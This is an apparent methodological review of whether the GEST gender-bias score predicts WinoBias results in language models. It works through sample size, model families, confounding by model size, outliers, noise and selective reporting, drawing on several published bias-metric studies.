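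*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) follows this advice with fifteen models and puts the standard error of a rank correlation at about 0.27 when the true value is near zero. The same formula, $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, gives 0.32 for eleven models. A sample of this size can distinguish strong agreement from none, but it is too small to show whether one new score predicts WinoBias results slightly better than another.

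### Eleven models, five families

The interval of 0.81 to 0.99 assumes that each model is a separate piece of evidence. But the eleven fall into roughly five families:

| Family | Models in the GEST check |
|---|---|
| XLM | XLM-RoBERTa-base, XLM-RoBERTa-large, XLM-RoBERTa-XL, XLM-V-base |
| BERT | BERT-base, mBERT, DistilBERT |
| ELECTRA | Base generator, large generator |
| RoBERTa | RoBERTa-base |
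| ALBERT | ALBERT-base |

Grouping the models into five families is partly a matter of judgement. DistilBERT clearly belongs with BERT, because its developers trained it to imitate BERT. But RoBERTa also has BERT's architecture, and XLM-RoBERTa is a multilingual version of RoBERTa, so a broader definition of a family could give fewer than five.

Biologists have the same problem when they compare species. Arcadia Science (2025) retells Joseph Felsenstein's example of 200 species that descend from two ancestors, with 100 identical daughter species each. The effective sample size is two. Any two traits that differ between the ancestors correlate at exactly 1 or −1 across the 200 species, because two points always lie on a straight line.

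Related language models behave similarly. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) built family trees of models using only the similarity of their outputs. The trees matched the known relationships among 111 open and 45 closed models, and the distances between models also predicted their benchmark scores. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they shared a developer or architecture or were similar in size.

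Suppose, as a pessimistic case, that the eleven models carry only as much information as five independent ones. The standard error of z is then $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.707, and the interval for z is 0.45 to 3.22, which corresponds to correlations from 0.42 to 0.997. This interval still excludes zero, but it includes correlations too weak to justify using one score in place of the other.

Nobody knows whether five is the right number. A formula by the survey statistician Leslie Kish gives a feel for how quickly dependence uses up a sample. If every pair among $n$ observations correlates at $c$, they are worth

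$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)c}$$

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies it to nine language models that act as judges of other models' answers. Their errors correlate at 0.391 on average, so the nine are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. For eleven models, an average correlation of only 0.12 is enough to bring the effective number down to five. The formula is meant for averages, though. The loss of information about a correlation depends on how closely relatives resemble each other on both scores, so this is only a rough guide.

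Statistical methods can account for model families. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of multilingual benchmark results, fits a separate baseline for each family and lets the effect of model size differ between families. It warns that the confidence intervals would be too narrow without those terms. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a bootstrap, recomputing its correlations on many random resamples of the data. It resamples whole families instead of single models, so that models from the same family are included or left out together.

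Desai and colleagues had 53 models in 31 families. With only five families, these corrections work badly because they need a fair number of groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that both the family bootstrap and the matching formula for standard errors understate the uncertainty when there are few groups. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, tests that should give a false alarm 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time with panels of 11 to 20 models. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers with very few independent groups of models to describe the models they tested and not to generalise to others.

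Researchers can still run a simple check by leaving out each model family in turn and recomputing the correlation. *OmniVCBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about biological cells, does this in a case very similar to that of GEST. It reports a correlation of 0.94 between multiple-choice and open-ended scores across eleven models. In an analysis restricted to questions that all the models had answered, the correlation stayed between 0.922 and 0.971 as each family was left out. This shows that no single family produced the result, though it doesn't make the families independent. *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders* reports no such check. The most informative version would leave out the XLM family, which supplies more than a third of the points.

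Another check is to compute the correlation separately between and within model families. *Auditing Metrics for Synthetic Data Utility* (2026) does this for 21 variants of image datasets in seven families. One of its scores correlated with usefulness at 0.677 across the seven family averages, but at only 0.235 within families. If GEST followed the same pattern, it could help distinguish an XLM model from an ELECTRA model but would help little in choosing between two XLM models. The eleven models here fall into five families, two of which have a single member, so both correlations would be very uncertain. A plot of the eleven models, coloured by family, would show most of what can be learned.

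### What the p-value rejects

The p-value of the GEST correlation is 1.06 × 10⁻⁵. With eleven independent models, two unrelated scores would produce such a result about once in 94,000 attempts. To get a p-value, one usually converts r into

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

and compares it with the t distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom. For r = 0.95 and n = 11, t is about 9.1. With five models it would be 5.3 and the p-value would be about 0.013, more than a thousand times as large.

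The same formula, turned round, gives the smallest correlation that reaches p < 0.05:

| Number of independent models | r needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 11 | 0.60 |
| 12 | 0.58 |
| 19 | 0.46 |

The last two rows apply to *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022), which compared scores on 19 models, or on 12 where a test required the models to generate text. In samples this small, a true correlation of 0.4 will usually fail to reach significance, so a non-significant result doesn't show that two scores are unrelated. Correlations that do reach significance will tend to be overestimates, because only high values can reach it.

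For GEST, the p-value shows that the correlation is not zero, provided at least a handful of the eleven models are independent. But a nonzero correlation is to be expected, because language models' scores tend to correlate with each other whatever they measure. In *benchmark correlations*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 0.73. Even for benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, it is 0.68. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds an average correlation of 0.79 among its benchmarks, and every pair correlates positively.

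Those are tests of ability, mostly on chat models, so they are only a loose comparison for bias scores. Still, the interval for eleven independent models, 0.81 to 0.99, lies just above both averages, while the interval for five easily includes them. If there are effectively only five independent models, the GEST correlation might be no higher than that between two ordinary benchmarks on different subjects.

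The evidence for bias tests is more mixed. Desai and colleagues find that benchmarks labelled as measuring bias often rank models in unrelated or even opposite ways, so a correlation of 0.95 looks impressive by comparison. They also find that results from the same benchmark for two different groups (gender and race, say) agree more than results for gender from two different benchmarks. Two scores built from ratios of pronoun probabilities should therefore be compared with other pairs that share a design, where a high correlation is less surprising.

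Perlitz and colleagues suggest judging a new benchmark's correlation with a reference by comparing it to the correlations of many other benchmarks with the same reference, rather than to a fixed threshold such as 0.8. For GEST, that would mean correlating WinoBias with several older bias scores, and with some scores unrelated to gender, on the same eleven models.

The comparison should include predictors that are already available. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict the effects of changes at a company, and its ranking of twelve models correlated at 0.92 with their ranking on real changes. The paper also tested two existing predictors. The price of a model's output put 67% of the pairs of models in the right order and a popular leaderboard 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The benchmark did better than either. For GEST, the equivalent predictors are a model's number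 of parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training) and an older stereotype score.

Comparing two predictors by eye is risky because both correlations come from the same models. Williams's test, which the psychologist James Steiger recommended in 1980, accounts for this and for the correlation between the two predictors. As an invented example, suppose that across the eleven models GEST correlates with WinoBias at 0.95, model size correlates with WinoBias at 0.85, and GEST and size correlate at 0.85. Williams's test gives t = 1.68 with 8 degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.13. Eleven models would not be enough to show that GEST's 3,565 handwritten sentences predict WinoBias better than parameter count does.

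### Model size as a common cause

Model size is a serious alternative explanation for a correlation because *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders* reports that larger models tend to have higher stereotype rates. On the first template, for example, the stereotype rate, recomputed from the published rates, is 1.13 for DistilBERT and 1.25 for XLM-RoBERTa-XL, by far the largest of the eleven models. If size also raises the WinoBias score, the two scores will correlate across models even if neither predicts the other among models of equal size.

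The partial correlation measures what remains once size has been taken into account. Write $r_{xy}$ for the correlation between the two bias scores, and $r_{xs}$ and $r_{ys}$ for their correlations with size. Then

$$r_{xy\cdot s} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xs}\,r_{ys}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xs}^2)(1-r_{ys}^2)}}.$$

Suppose two bias scores correlate at 0.85, and each correlates with model size at 0.9 (all figures are invented). Controlling for model size leaves a weak partial correlation of (0.85 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81), or about 0.21.

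The GEST result is harder to attribute to model size. With 0.95 in place of 0.85, the same calculation gives 0.14 / 0.19, or 0.74. To account for the whole correlation, size would have to correlate at about 0.975 with both scores, which is unlikely because mBERT's GEST score is unusually low for its size. The remaining 0.74 would be imprecise, though, with a Fisher interval from 0.20 to 0.93 (using a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-4}$) even if all eleven models are independent.

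The meaning of a low partial correlation depends on why model size affects the scores. If larger models react more strongly to any change in context, size produces a spurious correlation between the two scores, and controlling for it is right. If larger models learn more stereotypes from their training text, the scores agree because both reflect those stereotypes, and controlling for size removes part of what they are meant to measure. In that case, the GEST score could be a good measure of stereotypes and still be useless for predicting WinoBias, because the parameter count could be used instead.

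General capability raises the same problem as parameter count. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured it by taking the scores of a few dozen models on standard ability tests and extracting the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This component captured about 70% of the variation among chat models. They then correlated it with scores on safety and bias benchmarks, where higher meant safer.

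The results for bias differed greatly between tests. Winogender, a set of occupation-and-pronoun sentences much like WinoBias, had a rank correlation of 0.76 with capability, higher than the average of 0.68 among the ability tests. The correlation was 0.29 for CrowS-Pairs, which tests whether a model assigns higher probability to stereotyped sentences than to altered versions. For the ambiguous questions in BBQ, a question-answering test of social bias, the correlation was −0.37, so more capable models did somewhat worse.

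Winogender's high figure makes sense if a more capable model resolves more pronouns of any gender correctly. The WinoBias gap should be less affected because it is the difference between two accuracies, but it has to shrink as a system approaches 100% on both kinds of sentence. Desai and colleagues found a similar overlap for BBQ's accuracy score, which agrees more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. Ren and colleagues conclude that intuition is a poor guide to which tests follow capability. They recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability, which would take one extra line in a paper that proposes a bias score.

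### One extreme model

A single unusual model can create a high correlation on its own. Suppose ten models have two uncorrelated scores, each expressed in standard deviations from its mean. The squares of each score then add up to 10 (if the variance is computed by dividing by ten), and the products of the two scores add up to 0. Now suppose an eleventh model lies $d$ standard deviations above the mean of the first ten on both scores.

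The eleventh model moves both means up to $d/11$. Measured from the new means, the products add up to $d^2 - d^2/11 = 10d^2/11$, and the squares of each score add up to $10 + 10d^2/11$. Since r is the first sum divided by the second,

$$r = \frac{10d^2/11}{10 + 10d^2/11} = \frac{d^2}{11+d^2}.$$

At $d = 5$ the correlation is 25/36, or 0.69, which exceeds the significance threshold of 0.60 for eleven models even though there is no relationship among ten of them.

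To reach 0.95 this way, the extreme model would have to be more than 14 standard deviations out, so one outlier cannot fully explain the GEST correlation, though it could have inflated it. If the other ten models correlate at $r_0$, the formula becomes $(11r_0 + d^2)/(11 + d^2)$. A correlation of 0.84 among ten models rises to 0.95 when the eleventh is five standard deviations out on both scores. The obvious candidates are mBERT at the low end and XLM-RoBERTa-XL at the high end, and two extreme models at opposite ends would have a larger effect than one.

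*Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) documents such a case in machine translation, where researchers validate automatic scores by correlating them with human ratings of translation systems. For English-to-Kazakh translation, the correlation between the human ratings and BLEU, a widely used automatic score, fell from 0.85 to 0.58 when the outlying systems were removed. For some other languages, removing the outliers raised the correlations of certain scores, which is a reason to report the correlation both with and without them. For GEST, a researcher could recompute the correlation leaving out each of the eleven models in turn and report the range.

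Rank correlations also limit the influence of an extreme model. Epoch AI uses Spearman's coefficient because scores on two benchmarks often follow a curve rather than a straight line. The alternative is Kendall's coefficient, which *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) defines as the number of pairs of models that both scores rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the number of pairs.

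These coefficients have different scales, so each needs its own threshold. In Perlitz and colleagues' data, Pearson's r was typically about 0.2 higher than Kendall's coefficient for the same benchmarks. If two scores follow a normal distribution, an r of 0.95 corresponds to a Kendall coefficient of 0.80. Eleven models form 55 pairs, and at 0.80 the two scores would order five or six of those pairs differently.

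The GEST and WinoBias scores are both ratios, so it also makes sense to take their logarithms before computing Pearson's r. A score of 4 is three times as far above the neutral value of 1 as a score of 2, but only twice as far on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same. Taking logarithms would make little difference for the GEST scores because they are so close to 1, but it could matter for the WinoBias scores if those are more spread out.

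### Similar models and noisy scores

A correlation also depends on how different the models are. The eleven masked models range from small ELECTRA generators to one with billions of parameters. Someone choosing a model for an application will more likely compare a few of similar size. The same score will usually predict coreference bias less well among those, because the models differ less while the scatter around the line stays the same.

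If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, the loss can be calculated. Suppose that the models under comparison have only a fraction $k$ of the original spread in GEST scores. Then r falls to

$$r' = \frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + k^2r^2}}.$$

If the models' scores are half as spread out, a correlation of 0.95 falls to 0.84, and with a quarter of the spread it falls to 0.61. Perlitz and colleagues observed this effect in real benchmarks. Rankings from different benchmarks agreed less for neighboring models than for randomly chosen ones, and the top few models were almost never in the same order. The researchers recommend reporting the correlation for several sets of models, from wide to narrow. Epoch AI points out that one of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and that nearly any test will rank models released that far apart in the same way.

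A restricted range of models can also hide a score's predictive validity. A study that finds no correlation among five models of the same size does not show that the score would fail on a more varied set.

Noise has a similar effect. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance across models that comes from real differences between them and not from chance, such as which sentences happened to be in the test. If the chance errors in the two scores are independent, then

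$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_x \times \text{reliability}_y}.$$

In a hypothetical case, a bias score has a reliability of 0.7, a coreference gap has a reliability of 0.6, and their true correlation is 0.8. Measurement error lowers the expected observed correlation to 0.8 × √(0.7 × 0.6), or about 0.52. With eleven models, a correlation of that size would not be statistically significant, and a researcher might well conclude that the score does not predict the gap.

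Model rankings can be quite noisy. Desai and colleagues compared their results with earlier published ones on ten benchmarks without obvious formatting problems. The average rank correlation was 0.74, but only three models were available for the comparison.

For GEST, the formula also gives the minimum reliability implied by the observed correlation of 0.95. Since a true correlation cannot exceed 1, the product of the two scores' reliabilities must be at least 0.95², or about 0.90. If the scores are equally reliable, each must have a reliability of at least 0.95. These limits are approximate because r has sampling error. Reliabilities this high are plausible because a masked model returns the same probabilities each time and both scores average over many sentences. The performance gap of a trained coreference system is probably noisier because it also varies between training runs, so a lower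 correlation with that gap would not by itself show that GEST is a bad predictor.

The formula fails when the errors are not independent, for example if both scores depend on how strongly a model reacts to context. The observed correlation can then be higher than the true one, and dividing it by the square root to correct for noise would make the overestimate worse.

### Predicting the next model

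A developer with a twelfth masked model might want to use its GEST score to estimate its WinoBias score. The relevant margin of error is that of a single prediction, which is much wider than the interval for r suggests. Measure the WinoBias scores in standard deviations across the eleven models. The typical distance of a model from the fitted line is

$$s = \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-2}} = \sqrt{0.0975 \times \frac{10}{9}} = 0.33.$$

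For a new model with an average GEST score, the 95% prediction interval is plus or minus this distance multiplied by two factors. The first, $\sqrt{1+1/n}$, allows for uncertainty in the line's height. The second, 2.26, is the t value for 9 degrees of freedom. The interval is therefore ±(0.33 × 1.04 × 2.26), or about ±0.78 standard deviations.

Without the GEST score, the developer could only guess the average, with a margin of ±2.33. The score reduces that margin by about two-thirds, to ±0.78, but this range still extends from roughly the 22nd to the 78th percentile of models if the scores are normally distributed. The developer could learn little more from the GEST score than that her model is neither among the most nor among the least stereotyped on WinoBias. For a model two standard deviations from the average GEST score, the margin grows to ±0.91, because an error in the slope of the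 line has a larger effect further from the average.

These margins hold only if the new model resembles the old ones. If the eleven count as only five independent models, the same calculation gives ±1.26 for a model with an average score. A model from a new family, with different training data or a different way of splitting text into words, might not follow the line at all.

A correlation does not change when every score on one measure shifts by the same amount, although the fitted line does. Suppose a developer applies a debiasing method to all eleven models, and it lowers every GEST score by 0.05 but leaves the WinoBias scores unchanged. The correlation would still be 0.95, so it cannot show whether lowering one score lowers the other. To find that out, researchers have to change a model's bias and measure both scores.

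## Studies that compare many scores across ready-made models

Two studies in 2022 tested whether intrinsic scores predict downstream bias in general. Each computed several scores of both kinds for a set of published models, 19 in one study and five in the other, and reported every correlation. Both found little agreement between intrinsic and downstream scores. Their results also show that a single correlation picked out of many can easily mislead.

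### Nineteen models and no coreference

Cao and colleagues used three intrinsic scores and 19 models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, XLNet and GPT-2. CEAT adapts WEAT to models whose word vectors change with context, and here it measured whether words for a social group lie closer to pleasant or to unpleasant words. ILPS is the probability score of Kurita and colleagues, used here to measure how much more likely a word such as "happy" becomes when the sentence names a group. StereoSet measures how often a model rates a stereotyped sentence as more likely than an anti-stereotyped version of it.

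For two of the downstream measures, they fine-tuned the models to detect toxic comments or hate speech and recorded how often each one wrongly flagged harmless text that mentioned a given group. For the others, the models continued sentence openings from Wikipedia (a test called BOLD), and classifiers rated the continuations for toxicity, sentiment, stereotypes and regard for the group. None of the tasks was coreference resolution, so the study is evidence about whether intrinsic scores predict downstream bias in general, but not about whether any of them predicts a WinoBias gap.

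Each model's bias score was the variance of a measure across groups. Variance hides the direction of the bias, so a system that wrongly flags more comments about women can score the same as one that wrongly flags more comments about men. It also exaggerates large gaps. For example, if one system wrongly flags 4% of harmless comments about men and 10% of those about women, and another flags 4% and 22%, the second gap is three times as wide but its variance is nine times as large. One model with a wide gap can therefore dominate Pearson's r.

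The correlations for toxicity and sentiment were:

| Downstream measure | Gender, CEAT | Gender, ILPS | Race, CEAT | Race, ILPS | Religion, CEAT | Religion, ILPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection | −0.12 | 0.26 | −0.06 | −0.37 | 0.28 | −0.37 |
| Hate speech detection | −0.12 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.73 | 0.23 | −0.38 |
| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21 | −0.28 | 0.41 | −0.34 | 0.19 | −0.53 |
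| Sentiment of generated text | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.30 | −0.42 | −0.58 |

Thirteen of these 24 numbers are negative, and the average of all 24 is 0.01 (recomputed). They would be mostly positive if the intrinsic scores predicted downstream bias. StereoSet did no better; its correlation with stereotypes in generated text was −0.32 for gender, −0.18 for race and 0.10 for religion.

The two lower rows cover only 12 models, because Cao and colleagues left out seven whose training does not suit them to generating text. To be significant, a correlation must have a magnitude of at least 0.58 with 12 models or 0.46 with 19. Only three of the 24 correlations meet these thresholds: 0.73, 0.67 and, barely, −0.58. The paper describes significant negative correlations for religion on both toxicity and sentiment, but the toxicity correlation of −0.53 does not reach the threshold for 12 models.

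### Four attempts to repair the mismatch

The scores might agree poorly only because they were badly matched. For instance, CEAT used pleasant and unpleasant words, while three of the four downstream measures in the table concern toxicity. Cao and colleagues tried four ways to fix this.

| Repair | Scores compared | r before | r after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity words in CEAT | CEAT and generated toxicity, gender | 0.21 | 0.91 |
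| Toxicity words in CEAT | CEAT and toxicity detection, gender | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Toxicity words in CEAT | CEAT and hate speech detection, race | −0.05 | 0.49 |
| Only groups that both tests cover | StereoSet and regard, race | −0.08 | 0.19 |
| Only groups that both tests cover | StereoSet and generated stereotypes, race | −0.18 | 0.08 |
| Prompts from StereoSet's own data | StereoSet and generated stereotypes, race | −0.18 | 0.02 |
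| Prompts without loaded content | CEAT and generated sentiment, religion | −0.42 | 0.11 |

The new word lists helped most. They were 20 toxic and 20 "anti-toxic" words that the team picked by hand from a collection of online comments. Eight of the nine correlations between CEAT and the toxicity measures rose and the ninth stayed the same, raising their average from 0.11 to 0.39 (recomputed). CEAT's correlations with sentiment fell for gender and race, as expected if the new lists made CEAT a more specific measure of toxicity.

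The jump to 0.91 is the best evidence in the study that an intrinsic score can track a downstream measure, but it is an isolated result. If the 12 models were independent, its 95% interval would be 0.70 to 0.97. The words came from the same comments that the toxicity detectors were trained on, yet the gender correlation for those detectors reached only 0.04, so matching the words was evidently not enough. Because the variance score squares the gaps, one or two models may also have produced much of the 0.91.

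The other repairs had smaller effects. StereoSet's race category contains dozens of nationalities, such as Ghanaian and Ukrainian, while BOLD has four racial groups. Restricting both datasets to roughly the same four groups raised the correlations by about 0.25, but the p-values were still 0.56 and 0.80. Using StereoSet's own sentences as prompts raised the correlation from −0.18 to 0.02. With only 12 models, changes of this size could easily be noise.

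Cleaning the prompts had a larger effect on CEAT. Some of the Wikipedia openings about religion were toxic or stereotyped, and after the team removed these, CEAT's correlation with sentiment rose from −0.42 to 0.11. The puzzling negative correlation was gone, but the new one was too weak to be useful. The paper also reports that StereoSet's correlation with generated stereotypes increased to 0.10 after cleaning, but the table of original results already gives 0.10, so it is unclear how much it improved.

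### Multiple testing and selective reporting

At the 5% threshold, one in 20 comparisons between unrelated scores will look significant, so 24 comparisons should produce 1.2 false alarms on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 71%, and the chance of three or more would be 12%. Cao and colleagues' tests share models and scores, which makes false alarms more likely to occur together. Their three significant results out of 24, one of them in the wrong direction, would therefore not be very surprising even if the scores were unrelated.

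The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 24 tests the threshold becomes 0.0021, and only the correlation of 0.73 between ILPS and hate speech detection for race remains significant (p is about 0.0004). The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It ranks the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/24, the second smallest with twice that, and so on. With this method, too, only the 0.73 correlation remains significant.

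If a paper had introduced ILPS as a new score and reported only that correlation, readers would have seen a strong and highly significant validation across 19 models. They would not have known that, on the same models and for the same racial groups, the score correlated at −0.37 with bias in toxicity detection. A researcher can report selectively without being dishonest, by trying several criteria, deciding for plausible reasons that some were unsuitable, and writing up the one that worked. Even when each author runs only one check, papers that find a high correlation may be more likely to be published or to report it.

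To judge a single validation correlation, a reader therefore needs to know how many others the researcher could have reported. GEST has four templates, WinoBias has two types of sentence, and the coefficient can be Pearson's or Spearman's, computed on the raw ratios or their logarithms. That makes 32 possible correlations, without considering other benchmarks. There is no sign that the GEST team tried more than one. If the eleven models were independent, luck across 32 attempts would not explain the result, since 32 times the p-value is still only 0.0003. If the models carry only as much information as five independent ones, the p-value is about 0.013, and correcting for four attempts would raise it above 0.05.

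Selection can also inflate a real correlation. If a score's true correlation with each of ten benchmarks were 0.85, a researcher who measured all ten correlations on eleven models and reported the highest would typically report about 0.95, assuming independent sampling errors. The inflation would be smaller if the same eleven models were used for every benchmark, because the errors would be partly shared.

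A correlation also depends on which data points are included. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) supports its new score, BiasLens, with many correlations, both strong (0.79 with a WEAT-type score) and weaker (0.49 with a perplexity-based measure on one model). Reporting them all is better practice than reporting a single figure. But for these comparisons, the paper kept only occupations on which the older measure had found significant bias. Dropping the occupations near zero tends to widen the spread of the remaining points, which can raise a correlation by itself.

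*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* shows how a result can depend on such choices. It found significant agreement among eight tests of age bias on how to rank models (p = 0.012). Dropping the two tests that had been uninformative about gender raised the p-value to 0.054. Dropping instead the two that were nearly uninformative about age raised it to 0.14. The first p-value alone would have looked convincing, but the paper reports all three, so readers can see how fragile the agreement is.

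Researchers who validate a bias score can avoid this problem by choosing the models, the criterion and the coefficient before computing anything, and then publishing every comparison. This would take very little effort, since the models and benchmarks are public.

### Five models and a trained coreference system

Delobelle and colleagues come closer to the question of coreference than the GEST check, which has no comparison with trained coreference systems. In their first draft, from 2021, the only downstream task was predicting people's occupations from short biographies. They measured bias as the difference between men and women in how often the system recognised the right occupation. For the published version, they also fine-tuned the models on OntoNotes and tested them on the Type 1 sentences of WinoBias.

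The study compares five models: BERT-base, BERT-large, multilingual BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa-base. The WinoBias result's correlations with the five intrinsic scores and with occupation prediction ranged from −0.05 to 0.72. None of these is significant, because with five models r must reach 0.88. Chance alone would produce one or two significant correlations among the 28 in the comparison. There were two, 0.89 and 0.94, both between intrinsic scores.

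This is weak evidence in either direction. The 95% interval for the highest WinoBias correlation, 0.72, runs from −0.44 to 0.98. With five models, even a true correlation of 0.8 would reach significance only about one time in three. Four of the five are also closely related. The paper's statement that there is "no tangible evidence" that intrinsic bias relates to extrinsic bias is accurate, but so few models were unlikely to provide any.

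Occupation prediction correlated negatively with most of the intrinsic scores, most strongly at −0.80. Delobelle and colleagues say this is expected because the occupation measure rises with bias. That explanation works only if the intrinsic scores fall as bias rises, but WEAT-type scores normally rise with it too. If they did here, models that looked more biased on the intrinsic test tended to be less biased at predicting occupations. The interval for −0.80 runs from −0.99 to 0.28, so the sign is uncertain.

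Their experiment on templates uses more data. Researchers who apply WEAT to a model like BERT put each word into a template, a short sentence that supposedly adds no meaning, such as "This is the ___." Delobelle and colleagues drew 20 random samples of occupations and scored each sample with eleven templates, nine of them supposedly neutral. If neutral templates add no meaning, the samples that look most biased with one template should also look most biased with another.

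Scores from different templates often disagreed. When the study represented each sentence by a single vector, scores from "There is the ___." had correlations of −0.25 to 0.39 with scores from the next eight templates in its list, six of them supposedly neutral. Using the vector of the inserted word instead improved agreement, and the same eight correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.92. An intrinsic score that changes this much with an arbitrary choice of template cannot reliably predict downstream results, and a researcher could get a better or worse validation result just by switching templates.

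The team advises against scores that use word vectors directly. They recommend probability-based scores (such as that of Kurita and colleagues), a WEAT variant that uses the inserted word's own vector, and tests on the downstream task itself. The template experiment supports the warning about vectors. The case for the WEAT variant is weaker because it depends partly on an apparent link with occupation prediction across the five models.

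Four of their five models, at least in some version, are among the eleven in the GEST check, so coreference systems have already been trained from those four. Fine-tuning the other seven for coreference would provide the comparison needed to test the claim of predictive validity.

### Bias tests on current models

More recent studies mostly compare tests of the finished model's answers, because the weights of leading models are often unavailable. They examine whether different tests rank the same models in the same order. If the tests disagree, a score's correlation with one of them is weak evidence that it correlates with the others.

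Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, compared three methods on five models: multiple-choice questions from BBQ, ratings by a language model, and changes in the sentiment of a model's text when the prompt named a different group. They used the same nationalities in all three. Llama 3.1 8B came last on BBQ, second on the ratings and third on sentiment. It did poorly on BBQ partly because it often replied "Not answerable", which BBQ marked as wrong even where caution was defensible. One flaw in the comparison is that the model that did the rating was also one of the five tested.

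*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* is a larger study that includes WinoBias. It rebuilt ten tests of occupational gender bias and ran them on ten frontier models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. It measured agreement between the tests with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all tests rank the models identically and close to 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. For the eight tests that distinguished between models, W was 0.07, no better than chance (p = 0.83).

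The published scores also make it possible to correlate WinoBias with each of the other seven:

| Test compared with WinoBias | r across ten models (recomputed) |
|---|---|
| Choosing between equal job candidates (nine models) | 0.54 |
| Writing personas | 0.42 |
| Sentiment of free text | 0.13 |
| Yes-or-no decisions about people | −0.05 |
| Agreeing with mirrored statements | −0.17 |
| Survey of workplace opinions | −0.43 |
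| Writing reference letters | −0.54 |

None of these correlations is significant, and they average about zero. The extremes also depend heavily on Mistral Large, whose WinoBias score of 0.83 is far above the next highest, 0.45. Without it, the correlation with reference letters changes from −0.54 to 0.13.

The tests are too noisy to show that WinoBias is unrelated to the rest. Each used only 12 to 40 items, and the reliability was 0.57 for WinoBias and 0.56 for the hiring test. Even if the two measured exactly the same thing, their expected correlation would be only about 0.56, close to the observed 0.54. Adding six weaker models raised the reliability of the persona test from 0.39 to 0.71 but did not improve agreement between tests. WinoBias and the hiring test were not run on the weaker models, so it is unknown whether those two would agree on a more varied set.

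There is firmer evidence that the scores differ in the direction of bias. On average, the models resolved pronouns in line with male stereotypes on WinoBias (0.27) but favoured women when choosing between equal candidates (−0.37). A developer could not infer from the WinoBias result which sex the models would favour in hiring.

Desai and colleagues used 53 models to study what predicts the correlation between two benchmarks' scores. Sharing a scoring format, such as multiple choice, had about twice the effect of sharing a subject (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). The benchmarks tested reasoning, comprehension and refusal, not bias, but the result strengthens the suspicion that GEST and WinoBias scores correlate partly because both are ratios of pronoun probabilities.

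Agreement between benchmarks also depends on how they present groups. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) finds that pairs of similar bias benchmarks correlate positively for gender, race and religion in a comparative setting, but that few correlations are significant in an isolated one, where each group appears on its own. It attributes this partly to low scores in the isolated setting, which for one pair of benchmarks were mostly between 0 and 0.2. Pikuliak likewise found remarkably consistent bias patterns across his twelve chat models, and when models differ so little, tests are less likely to agree on how to rank them.

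Where current models do differ, the differences may be between model families rather than within them. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examined 24 reward models, which score other models' answers during training. Their benchmark performance was associated with racial and religious bias. Once each family's average was subtracted from both measures, however, the correlations were −0.06 and −0.01, so performance did not predict which model in a family was less biased.

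### From test scores to realistic tasks

In all these comparisons, the downstream test is the thing being predicted. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) asked whether such tests themselves predict bias in ordinary use. They gave WinoBias sentences to seven chat models from two families and asked whom the pronoun referred to. They also measured how often the models continued phrases like "accountant is" with male or female words. Then they had the same models write bedtime stories, user personas and English exercises about people in the 40 WinoBias occupations, and counted the pronouns.

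Among the three Llama 2 models, the middle-sized one was the least biased on every short test. On the longer texts, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected by chance. On the measure that used WinoBias, it was not the least biased in any of the three writing tasks. This would happen by chance about 30% of the time, so it is weak evidence that WinoBias fails as a predictor. Still, the study does not support the assumption that WinoBias succeeds, and results on the realistic tasks were also inconsistent with each other. Even a score that predicted WinoBias results perfectly might be useless for predicting bias in the stories a model writes.

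*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* directly tested whether a model's associations predict its decisions, for social class instead of gender. It measured how strongly eight current models linked certain Chilean surnames to high status, and whether they favoured those surnames when judging otherwise identical applicants. The author fixed the analysis plan before running the models and corrected the secondary tests for multiple testing. Across models, the correlation between association and favouritism was 0.201 (p = 0.633).

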